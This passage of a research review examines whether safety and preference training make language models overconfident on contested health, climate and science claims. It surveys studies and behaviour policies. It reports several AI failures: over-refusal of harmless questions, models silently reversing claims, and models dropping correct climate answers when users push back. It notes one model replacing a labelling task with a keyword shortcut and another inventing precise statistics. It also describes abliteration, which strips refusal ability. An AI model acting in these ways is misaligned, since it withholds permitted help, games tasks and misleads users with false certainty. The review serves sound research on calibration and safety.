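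Preference training had a much larger effect than this. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model silently reversed 6.2% of disagreeable safety documents before preference training and 46.9% after it. The share it reported faithfully fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share it reported with weakened wording rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. The model learned to replace doubtful claims with their opposites far more than it learned to express doubt. But preference training uses all kinds of data, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from safety examples.

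Models can become overconfident about ordinary facts without safety data. In *The Alignment Paradox*, five tuned models made between 10 and 35 times as many errors at 95% confidence or higher as their base versions. The number of these errors from the Tülu 3 model kept rising even during training on checkable tasks, which doesn't involve a misinformation rule.

### Training only against misinformation

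Raza and colleagues trained models to reject false claims. They collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false, paired each with a correction, and mixed them with about 30,600 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples. Four small models rejected an average of 45.8% of 200 new false claims before this training and 76.0% after it.

Every claim in that test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. It included no true claims that sound suspicious and no contested ones, so it can't distinguish a model that has become better at recognizing falsehoods from one that simply says "no" more often.

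After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned general patterns of misinformation. The model did generalize beyond health, but it could have learned either to recognize misinformation or to deny claims out of habit. A habit of denial is what we would expect if safety training makes models overstate certainty on contested claims.

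They also varied the share of false claims in the training data for a Mistral model. Raising it from 0% to 5% increased rejection from 47.5% to 79.0% and accuracy on TruthfulQA from 42.3% to 55.8%. Raising it from 5% to 20% increased rejection by another 6 points but accuracy by only 1, and the score on general exam questions fell from 57.9 to 55.2. These last differences are small, but a model that was starting to deny claims indiscriminately would produce this pattern.

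Raza and colleagues want to restrict such training to clearly discredited falsehoods, with extra human oversight for contested claims. This keeps contested claims from being labelled false, but it doesn't prevent the model from rejecting them too. A model that has seen only false claims in this format has no examples of claims it shouldn't reject.

Testing models on matched true and false material can separate better judgement from general distrust. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 196 false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, each paired with a legitimate one. Models first rated each notice's credibility and could then act on it with simulated tools. A short warning about misinformation cut the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate notices the model acted on correctly from 89%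 to 48%. A test with only false notices would have missed the second drop. The warning was more selective for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which acted on 52% of false notices instead of 72% and acted correctly on 92% of legitimate ones instead of 99%.

Learning about misinformation doesn't have to cause distrust of all claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o mini rated how believable true and false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. A briefing on misinformation tactics widened the gap between its average ratings for true and false claims by 1.29 points. The gap widened by only 0.23 points among people who read the briefing, but they became more sceptical of false claims and not of true ones.

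The two studies show that an instruction to watch out for misinformation can have quite different side effects, depending on the model and on what the instruction contains. But they tested warnings and briefings in prompts, not safety training, and a wider gap between ratings of true and false claims doesn't guarantee sensible ratings for claims that fall in between.

### Removing refusal from a finished model

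Researchers can also weaken a model's safety behaviour after training and see whether its certainty changes. A common technique, abliteration, is to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from those it accepts, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. If the mechanism that produces refusals also suppresses expressions of doubt, removing it should make the model express doubt more often.

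*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found the opposite when it compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with their edited versions. The models made 21,600 predictions in all about whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. They also had to give a confidence level and write a one-sentence "confession" against their own decision. After the edit, words expressing risk or doubt in those confessions fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 for Qwen.

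On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's average confidence fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. When the models answered the same question five times, they were about as consistent after the edit as before it.

This result slightly favors the rival prediction, that safety training makes models more cautious, because the refusal direction seems to contribute to the models' use of doubt words. But the result depends on which words are counted. Both edited models used more concessions, such as "although" and "despite". When Fafuła counted concessions and doubt words together, the total rose for Gemma and still fell for Qwen. The word list was also compiled after the experiment, so this finding is exploratory.

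This experiment has a larger limitation as evidence about safety training. Abliteration removes the model's ability to refuse but leaves the rest of its training, including anything it learned about which claims to deny, so the model could still insist that fluoride is harmless. The experiment also used stock forecasts, which have no official answer and no connection with misinformation.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful could also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. They trained a small add-on that pushed Llama 3 8B towards false answers, then ran it in reverse to make the model more truthful. At the strongest setting, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 14.4 to 26.1, but the share of harmful requests it carried out on AdvBench, a safety test, rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. They traced part of this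 trade-off to attention heads, components that move information between words, some of which appeared to contribute to both refusals and false answers.

The experiment changed truthfulness and observed what happened to refusal, so it does not show that safety training makes models less truthful. A gentler setting also weakens the case for a fixed trade-off between truthfulness and refusal, since it raised the TruthfulQA score to 15.6 while the model carried out only 2.2% of harmful requests. The researchers measured whether answers were true but did not measure how sure the model was of them.

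One of the paper's examples shows that a model can refuse less without being better calibrated. Asked about crime rates by race, the aligned model declines to answer. The version labelled "truthful" lists rates per 100,000 people, including 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9. The repeated digits suggest that the model made these figures up, yet it gave them to one decimal place.

### The evidence for too much caution

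The rival prediction has much more direct evidence, at least for refusals. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses such questions has learned to respond to their wording rather than their meaning.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of four large models on this test. In English, alignment increased refusals of harmless questions in three of the four models, but by very different amounts. The aligned Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of these questions and the unaligned version 1%. For Qwen3 32B the figures were 11% and 2%, and for Qwen2.5 72B they were 9% and 7%. The aligned Llama 3.3 70B refused slightly fewer than its unaligned version, 7% against 8%.

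Experiments that vary the amount of safety data give similar results. Meta trained versions of Llama 2 on the same helpfulness data and increasing amounts of safety data, and the versions with more safety data refused more borderline but harmless questions. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different shares of safety examples into maths training for three smaller models, and the models trained on safer mixtures generally refused more of the XSTest questions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained several open models, including Olmo 3 7B, and found that safety training often increased refusals of harmless prompts closely matched to harmful ones.

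A small amount of data can change a model's behaviour. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts after fine-tuning on examples of which about 5% were refusals. So we can't assume that safety data has small side effects just because it makes up a small share of a recipe like Olmo 3's.

Whether the data includes contrasting examples matters at least as much. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on safety examples with and without 100 harmless requests. Without them, the models refused up to 54.7% of the harmless questions in the test. Adding them reduced these refusals substantially but raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

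In exaggerated refusal, a model applies a lesson from its safety examples too broadly. This supports the mechanism by which safety training might add to overconfidence, although refusing too often is a different behaviour from overstating certainty. It also suggests that including contested claims and surprising true ones among the safety examples could help.

Refusing to answer is different from expressing doubt, however. A parent who asks about fluoride and is told "I can't help with that" learns nothing about the evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed how 16 models word their refusals and found no hedging in any of the refusals it coded. Training a model on many refusals gives it many examples of firm refusal and few of uncertainty. High scores for exaggerated refusal therefore don't show that a model hedges its factual claims.

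Even an increase in hedging can be misleading. When Zahraei and colleagues directly asked seven models to summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, the models altered between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claims and almost never by reversing them. A phrase such as "the author alleges" counts as a hedge, but a reader will probably take it as a sign that the claim is false. Counting hedges would therefore make these summaries look more cautious when they were more dismissive.

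There is less evidence that safety training adds boilerplate caution than that it increases refusals. The studies above count refused requests, so they miss needless warnings added to full answers. No study seems to have compared how often models trained with and without safety data add such warnings when answering factual questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would be to train several versions of one open base model that differ only in their safety data. This is practical with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, because their developers have published the training data as well as the models. An easier first step would be to ask contested questions of two existing models, the Tülu 3 version trained without safety data and the standard version.

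The full experiment needs at least three versions of the model: one trained on all the data, one trained without the examples about misinformation, and one trained without any safety data. For the second and third versions, the researchers would replace the missing examples with harmless ones of similar length and style, written by the same source. Kanaan and colleagues did something similar when they trained a control model only on legitimate notices, with the same training budget. They also trained each version three times, which matters because one of their effects was unstable from run to run.

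The questions should fall into four groups:

- contested claims on sensitive topics, such as fluoride exposure before birth
- contested claims on neutral topics, such as the date of an archaeological site
- settled claims on sensitive topics, such as whether vaccines cause autism
- settled claims on neutral topics, such as the boiling point of water

Independent experts would rate the strength of the evidence so that researchers could match the sensitive and neutral contested claims. The settled groups should include both true and false claims, to reveal any general habit of denial. The contested groups should include both cases in which official bodies assert an effect on weak evidence and cases in which they deny one, to test for a lean towards official positions.

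For each answer, researchers would record the model's probability for the claim, its stated confidence and how assertive the prose sounds. They would count refusals separately, because leaving them out could make a model look more or less certain than it is. The automatic tests by Madras and colleagues already separate hedges from disclaimers, so a study could distinguish "the evidence is limited" from "please consult a doctor". Researchers would also need to define hedging carefully. A grading instruction in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and qualifying caveats all as hedging, but an answer could include an opposing argument only to dismiss it.

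The main result would be how much more safety data increases the share of unhedged answers on sensitive contested claims than on neutral ones. Suppose the share rises from 45% to 60% on sensitive claims and from 40% to 42% on neutral ones. The effect specific to sensitive topics is then 15 − 2 = 13 points. To detect a 10-point effect reliably, researchers would need roughly 800 independent questions in each group, although fewer might be enough because every version of the model answers the same questions. Fifty rewordings of one question about fluoride wouldn't count as 50 independent questions.

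The competing explanations predict different patterns when safety data is added:

| Explanation | Contested, sensitive | Contested, neutral | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data causes false certainty about sensitive topics | Firmer answers | Little change | Little change |
| Safety data makes models firmer in general | Firmer answers | Firmer answers | Firmer answers |
| Safety data causes excess caution | More hedges or refusals | Little change | More hedges or refusals on sensitive topics |
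| Other training causes the overconfidence | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Comparing the second and third versions would show whether any effect comes from misinformation examples in particular or from learning to refuse. Testing each version before and after preference training would show whether the effect appears before or during that stage. If the wording became firmer while the model's probabilities stayed the same, developers could concentrate on the tone of their examples, because the model's estimate of the evidence would not have changed.

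## How certain do models sound on contested health, climate and science questions?

Language models often rate weakly supported claims as better supported than experts do. When they rewrite a cautious claim, most make it firmer more often than softer, even on topics that misinformation rules are unlikely to cover. When a user disputes a settled fact, some models concede and others become firmer. None of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version, so they don't show which part of training is responsible.

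### Recovering the confidence of climate scientists

Many statements in IPCC reports end with a confidence label, such as "(medium confidence)". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements in *CLIMATEX*. They hid the labels on 300 and asked three models of the time to label each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence.

GPT-4 labeled 44.3% of the statements correctly, or 47.0% when given four examples. Random guessing would get 25%, and three college-educated volunteers who weren't scientists got 36.2%.

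To see which way the errors went, the researchers scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). The table shows the average score for the statements in each group. Both models were given four examples.

| IPCC label | Correct score | GPT-4 | Command-XL (Cohere) | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
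| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

Both models and the volunteers rated the low- and medium-confidence statements too high. GPT-4 correctly labeled only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements, and it used the label "low" six times in the whole test.

The scale produces some of this pattern. Mistakes on low-confidence statements, whose correct score is 0, can only count as overconfidence, and mistakes on very-high-confidence statements can only count as underconfidence. Random guessing would average 1.5 in every row. GPT-4's scores fell between random guessing and the correct scores, and its average over all 300 statements was 1.60, close to the correct 1.50. Its main fault was therefore that it distinguished poorly between weak and strong evidence, which would make an assistant sound too sure about weak findings and not sure enough about solid ones. Command-XL did lean towards overconfidence,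 with an overall average of 2.18.

Some of the models' success may have come from memorization. They were about twice as good at distinguishing confidence levels in the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as in the two later ones. But the reports cover different subjects, so Lacombe and colleagues couldn't be sure that memorization caused the difference.

### Longer reasoning and web search

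The same team repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 48.7% of the statements correctly without searching the web, hardly better than GPT-4 two years earlier. A much smaller model that the team trained on the remaining labelled statements got 53.7%.

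A model can do fairly well on this test without any knowledge of climate science. OpenAI's o3 responded that labelling all 300 statements would take too long, and eventually wrote a short program that chose labels by searching for particular words. For example, the program chose "high" for sentences containing "very likely" and "medium" for those containing "suggest". It got 40.7% right, more than the volunteers.

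Most models in the later test overrated the evidence on average. Llama 3 70B overrated it most, by 0.44 points on the 0-to-3 scale, but Llama 3 8B, from the same developer, showed almost no average bias. These averages also seem sensitive to how the test is run. On the same 300 statements, GPT-3.5's average was 0.05 points too low in the 2023 paper and 0.23 points too high in the 2025 paper. A small bias in either direction therefore isn't strong evidence about how a model was trained.

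The researchers also varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering, from zero to 24,576 tokens (words or parts of words). A little reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The model also became more certain, overrating the evidence by 6% on average with no reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens.

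A second dataset showed the same tendency. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades how strong the evidence is that a substance or exposure causes cancer. On 1,053 of these gradings, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 15.6% overconfident without reasoning and 35.6% overconfident with 320 tokens of reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4%.

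Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration, but they varied the reasoning budget of only one model, Gemini 2.5. As the budget grew, the model's accuracy on the climate statements first rose by ten correct labels out of 300, then fell to eighteen below the starting point, and recovered at the largest budgets. Chance may explain part of both the rise and the fall. A safer conclusion is that reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Gemini 2.5 is also well behind the best current models, which may behave differently.

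In the cancer results, overconfidence means treating a substance as more certain to be carcinogenic than the IARC does, so the model was exaggerating a health risk. If misinformation rules had led it to dismiss health scares, we would expect it to understate such risks.

Web search helped far more than reasoning did. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%, which the researchers attribute to better access to evidence. But the IPCC prints each confidence label in the same sentence as the claim, so the model could have looked up the answer. Looking up a label would still help someone asking about a claim that a panel has rated, but many contested claims have never been rated.

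### How "may" becomes "is"

People also use assistants to summarize and rewrite what others have written, and a model can make claims sound more certain in the process. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The report mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

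The researchers gave five tuned models 397 one-sentence findings from fields such as biology, computer science and psychology. The models had to paraphrase each finding or rewrite it as if for *The New York Times*. They also had to paraphrase 800 sentences from X-ray reports or simplify them for a patient.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which of the two unlabelled texts, the original or the rewrite, sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. People agreed only weakly about these pairs, so single verdicts are unreliable and averages are more informative.

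Across the four tasks, the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model changed certainty more often when writing for a newspaper, and Gemini did so for 75% of findings. The next table divides the number of times each model raised certainty by the number of times it lowered it, so a figure above 1 means the model raised certainty more often.

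| Model | Scientific findings | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific findings, and Llama mostly made the X-ray reports more tentative.

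Part of the imbalance could arise because a cautious sentence has more room to become firmer than a confident one does. To check this, the researchers compared equal numbers of cautious and confident originals. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the cautious ones more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded confident.

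Not all larger models share the bias towards overstating certainty. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 31.7% of cases, compared with 49.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of findings but raised it in only 15.1%, so it must have lowered it in about 31%, twice as often. On X-ray reports, the same model nearly always erred towards more certainty. These figures suggest that the direction depends a good deal on the model and the task, although Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards overstatement.

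The distortion increased when the researchers made each model always pick its most probable next word, and most of the additional changes were towards greater certainty. Random variation in the models' word choice therefore doesn't explain the inflation.

The results were more lopsided for whole documents than for sentences. When models summarised or paraphrased 500 academic abstracts, they raised the certainty of claims between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers used a program to match claims in each abstract with those in the model's version, and they haven't yet tested this method against human judgements as thoroughly as the sentence comparisons.

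### Repeated rewriting and a partial repair

Language models may rewrite a claim several times before anyone reads it. A company might use one model to summarize a medical report, another to shorten the summary and a third to answer a patient's question about it. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times.

With scientific findings, most of the increase in certainty came in the first paraphrase, but with X-ray reports it continued in later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray report sentences more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. The researchers suggest this may be because X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings (4.84 against 1.54), so there are more to lose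 at each step.

They also tried to fix the problem by adding three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the certainty of the original. With all three, the share of altered paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of altered news versions fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. But around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of their source. A developer who looked only at the average change would miss this, because the increases and decreases would roughly cancel out. Such an instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it can't replace checking the rewrite against the source.

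### Does the distortion follow what the model believes?

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they reject, as a model that had learned to defend accepted views should. They asked models how far they supported or opposed each scientific finding, and found no meaningful link between a model's position and whether it raised or lowered the finding's certainty (a correlation of about −0.1).

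This fits the results of Zahraei and colleagues, who found that models mishandled claims they disagreed with when the topic was safety, but hardly at all when it was frontier science. The general tendency to make claims firmer may therefore be separate from the tendency to correct claims that sound like misinformation.

Belem and colleagues discuss two other possible causes. Models may have picked up the conventions of science journalism from their pretraining text, or post-training may have taught them to sound decisive. The researchers say their experiments don't establish post-training as the cause. Running the same test on the base versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, with a few examples of the task in the prompt, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

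Newspaper style probably doesn't fully explain why the models changed the certainty of findings. Human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, though the comparison isn't fair because the journalists had more context and different aims. Models also made findings sound more certain in plain paraphrases, which didn't call for newspaper style.

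### Claims that leave out their limits

A claim can overreach without using any confident words. "Statins reduced heart attacks in this trial" describes only the trial's patients, while "Statins reduce heart attacks," which linguists call a generic, states no limits and seems to apply to nearly everyone. Counting hedging words would not distinguish the two sentences, since neither contains a hedge.

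Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found in 2025 that language models replaced qualified claims with generics when summarizing scientific texts. In a 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues examined how people and models interpret generics. They wrote three versions of 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. They asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate how widely the conclusions applied and how credible they were. Each model answered in 50 separate runs.

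Laypeople rated the generics as more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. The two models rated them higher still, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. A scientist who writes a generic may expect colleagues to infer its limits, but a model treats it as a broad claim and repeats it to a reader who does the same.

Generalizing from one study is a different fault from dropping a "may", but the result is similar for a parent reading about fluoride. "Fluoride exposure before birth lowers children's reasoning scores" makes a general causal claim from one observational study. It also overstates the danger, which a rule against health scares should discourage.

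The ratings can't show why models write generics, because a model's answers to a survey may not reflect what shapes its summaries. Peters and colleagues claim only that their results narrow the possible explanations. The conclusions they used ranged from the safety of two vaccines to parents who ignore their children for their phones. Too few of these conclusions were on sensitive subjects to test whether models treat such subjects differently.

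### Vaccines and magnesium

The findings from biology, psychology and computer science count against any explanation that applies only to sensitive topics, because few misinformation rules can have much effect on what models write about software. Safety training might still make models sound more certain about everything, and none of these studies compared sensitive and neutral claims with equally strong evidence.

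Everyday health questions are a promising place to make that comparison. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, contrasts famous disputes, such as those over vaccines and fluoride, with questions that people ask assistants in private, such as whether magnesium will help them sleep or whether they should take a probiotic after antibiotics. McNeil argues that most of these private questions lack the decades of evidence behind vaccines or fluoride, yet assistants almost never answer "we don't know". These answers go unchallenged because only the person asking sees them.

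McNeil has an interest in the matter, having started Metafact in 2018 to give people better answers to health questions than a list of search results. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require counting overstated answers on both kinds of topic. The count would also have to recognize different ways of admitting doubt. For example, an answer that says "small trials have given mixed results" expresses much the same doubt as one that says "we don't know".

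The direction of the errors would be as informative as their number. Suppose the evidence that magnesium improves sleep is weak but not absent. A model that had learned to reject health misinformation might reply, "No, this is a myth," while one that had learned to please its users might reply, "Yes, magnesium relaxes the body and helps you sleep." Both answers are too certain, but we'd expect a misinformation rule to produce only the denial. If overstated answers about supplements mostly promise benefits, ordinary preference training is the more likely cause.

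Researchers would have to choose the neutral topics carefully. Seed oils, another of McNeil's examples, have become a political issue in the United States, and developers may well count exaggerated claims for supplements as health misinformation. Disputes about the date of an archaeological site would make a more neutral comparison, though fewer people care about the answers.

### When a user doubts settled science

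A model's certainty about a fact should depend on the evidence, not on how doubtful the user sounds. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied whether the user sounded neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The models produced 135,000 answers in all.

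A model judge gave nearly all the answers top marks for stating the science faithfully and found almost no false balance. The judge's scale was too coarse to detect smaller changes, so Cheon also measured how often the answers used language asserting the scientific consensus.

On climate questions, strong scepticism from the user almost tripled this measure in Llama, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen also asserted the consensus somewhat more (an increase of 0.054), but in a softer tone. Mistral barely changed (0.002). A worried user had almost no effect on any of the three models, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism rather than to emotion in general.

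Word counts probably exaggerate how much Llama's answers change. A judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and found the answer to the strong sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is real, but a reader might not notice it in a single answer.

The results also varied by subject. Llama became only slightly more assertive about vaccine facts when the user was strongly sceptical (an increase of 0.049, compared with 0.112 for climate facts). When the user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama became less assertive by 0.050, whereas it became more assertive by 0.133 when the user repeated a climate myth. Vaccine myths are the standard example of what safety training is supposed to make models resist, so if this training made Llama firmer on any subject, we'd expect it to be this one. Qwen reacted to doubts about vaccine facts much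 as it did to doubts about climate facts, so the weaker response on vaccine facts isn't common to all models.

In longer conversations, with five turns of growing pressure that ended in talk of conspiracies, Llama's average assertiveness score hardly moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 and its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen's answers weakened by 0.22 overall. Mistral's answers, which had barely changed in response to a single sceptical question, became firmer by 0.17. Cheon used few questions in this part and treats it as a demonstration that tests of single answers can miss such changes.

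To find out why Mistral had seemed so steady, Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it mostly failed to represent the user's scepticism. This explanation is tentative, because the reported margins of error suggest a sample of only about 50 prompts per model, and a classifier could succeed by detecting the extra words in a sceptical prompt. Still, a model that holds its position in one test may not hold it in a longer conversation.

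### When users push back against a correct answer

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London found far less resistance in a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Models initially answered about 90% of climate questions correctly in English, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026). The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and invented evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

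Every model changed its answers at least some of the time when the user disagreed. Some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came when the user first disagreed, before offering any evidence.

That figure describes how early the changes came. It doesn't mean that models abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, gives it as the share of models that changed their responses, which is hard to reconcile with all 15 having changed theirs.

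The two studies challenged the models differently, which could explain much of the gap between their results. Cheon's users mostly expressed their doubts along with the question, while the UNESCO team waited for an answer and then told the model it was wrong. A model that has learned to accept corrections may treat being told it is wrong as a request to try again. In Cheon's longer conversations, where users also applied pressure after earlier answers, Llama's statements of fact and Qwen's answers did weaken.

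Kitson quotes Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, who blames a "design flaw" that gives models an incentive to agree with their users. Preference training could well create this incentive, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. But challenging finished assistants can't show which training made them so easy to sway.

These results count against a simple version of the worry about safety training, that rules against misinformation make models stick to official positions whatever users tell them. Developers have good reason to train models to be firm on climate change, yet the models still gave way. Safety training may have made them firmer but had less effect than their tendency to please users. Repeating the challenges on uncontroversial facts, such as the boiling point of water, would show whether climate answers are easier or harder to shift.

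A model that gives way to an objection may not have been suitably uncertain to begin with. It can state a fact without a hedge and then, after one objection that adds no new evidence, state the opposite just as flatly.

The report also tested how well models handle evidence when nobody is pressuring them. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues. When they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging contested claims depends on this skill, because there is no agreed answer to remember.

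Models did even worse at predicting how climate policies interact. Kitson reports that the researchers asked 656 questions about whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, and checked the answers against En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator. The models averaged 33.8%, about the same as the 33.3% expected from guessing. An assistant that answered these questions as confidently as it states textbook facts would be badly overconfident.

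Average accuracy also varied by language: 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A model that sounds equally certain in all three would overstate its certainty most in Swahili.

Both groups of researchers challenged models on settled science, where the right response to a doubtful user is to explain the evidence and keep the same answer. Responding well is harder when the claim is contested. For example, an assistant might tell a parent that fluoride exposure before birth has no effect on reasoning, and the parent might object that a recent study found one. The assistant's first answer was too certain, so it should soften that answer without declaring that fluoride is harmful. A model that always gives way would go too far, while one that becomes firmer under pressure would make its original mistake worse.

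## How should a behaviour policy tell a model to handle disputed facts?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour policies that warn their models against overstating certainty, and the US government has set a similar condition for models that federal agencies buy. But these documents deal mostly with settled facts and questions of value, and give much less guidance on claims that experts dispute.

The exact wording of a behaviour policy matters because developers turn it into instructions for graders, whose judgements become rewards. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing such policies and listed eight open problems.

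### Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence

In the October 27, 2025 version of its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to "assume an objective point of view" unless a user or developer asks for something else. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give relevant context without taking a side.

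For topics with several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This works well when acceptance and evidence agree. For example, few experts accept that vaccines cause autism, and the evidence is strongly against it, so the claim deserves little space.

A contested claim can be widely accepted even when the evidence on part of it is thin. Dental and health organizations widely accept that fluoridated water is safe, but there is little evidence in either direction about exposure before birth. A model that went by acceptance would mention the doubts in passing, while one that went by evidence might spend half its answer on them. The rule doesn't specify which should count for more.

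The share of an answer given to each side also doesn't determine how certain the answer sounds. A model could devote nine-tenths of its answer to the reassuring studies and conclude either that "there is no risk" or that "a risk looks unlikely".

OpenAI also warned against false balance. It said the model should answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. One example is the question whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI approves the answer "Yes, of course they should!" and rejects one that begins by describing the question as complex.

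But the model has to decide whether a valid opposing view exists before it can apply this rule. If safety training had taught it to treat every doubt about fluoride as misinformation, it would see no valid opposing view and give a flat denial, while fully following the rule as it understood it.

The sample conversations under the objectivity rule would not correct this, because none of them concerns a contested empirical claim. They cover topics such as buying a dog from a breeder, taxing the wealthy, affirmative action and celebrating Independence Day.

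### Which rules give way to context

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Objectivity is a "user-level" default, which a user or developer can override only with an explicit instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't drift without anyone noticing, and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it.

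In the October 2025 version, the section on expressing uncertainty was only a "guideline", which context alone can override. If a user always prefers short, blunt answers, the model might therefore drop its hedges along with the padding. Some protection remains, because a separate rule against misleading people has a stronger status and also requires the model to clarify uncertainty when needed. A developer who wants the model to keep its hedges when a user asks for brevity would do better to give both rules the stronger status.

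Explicit instructions can also mislead users who don't know about them. OpenAI gave the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and noted that the user may not know about the instruction. Similarly, a company that sells water filters could tell the model to argue that tap water harms children. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but a parent reading the answer could not detect the instruction.

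### What OpenAI kept in October 2026

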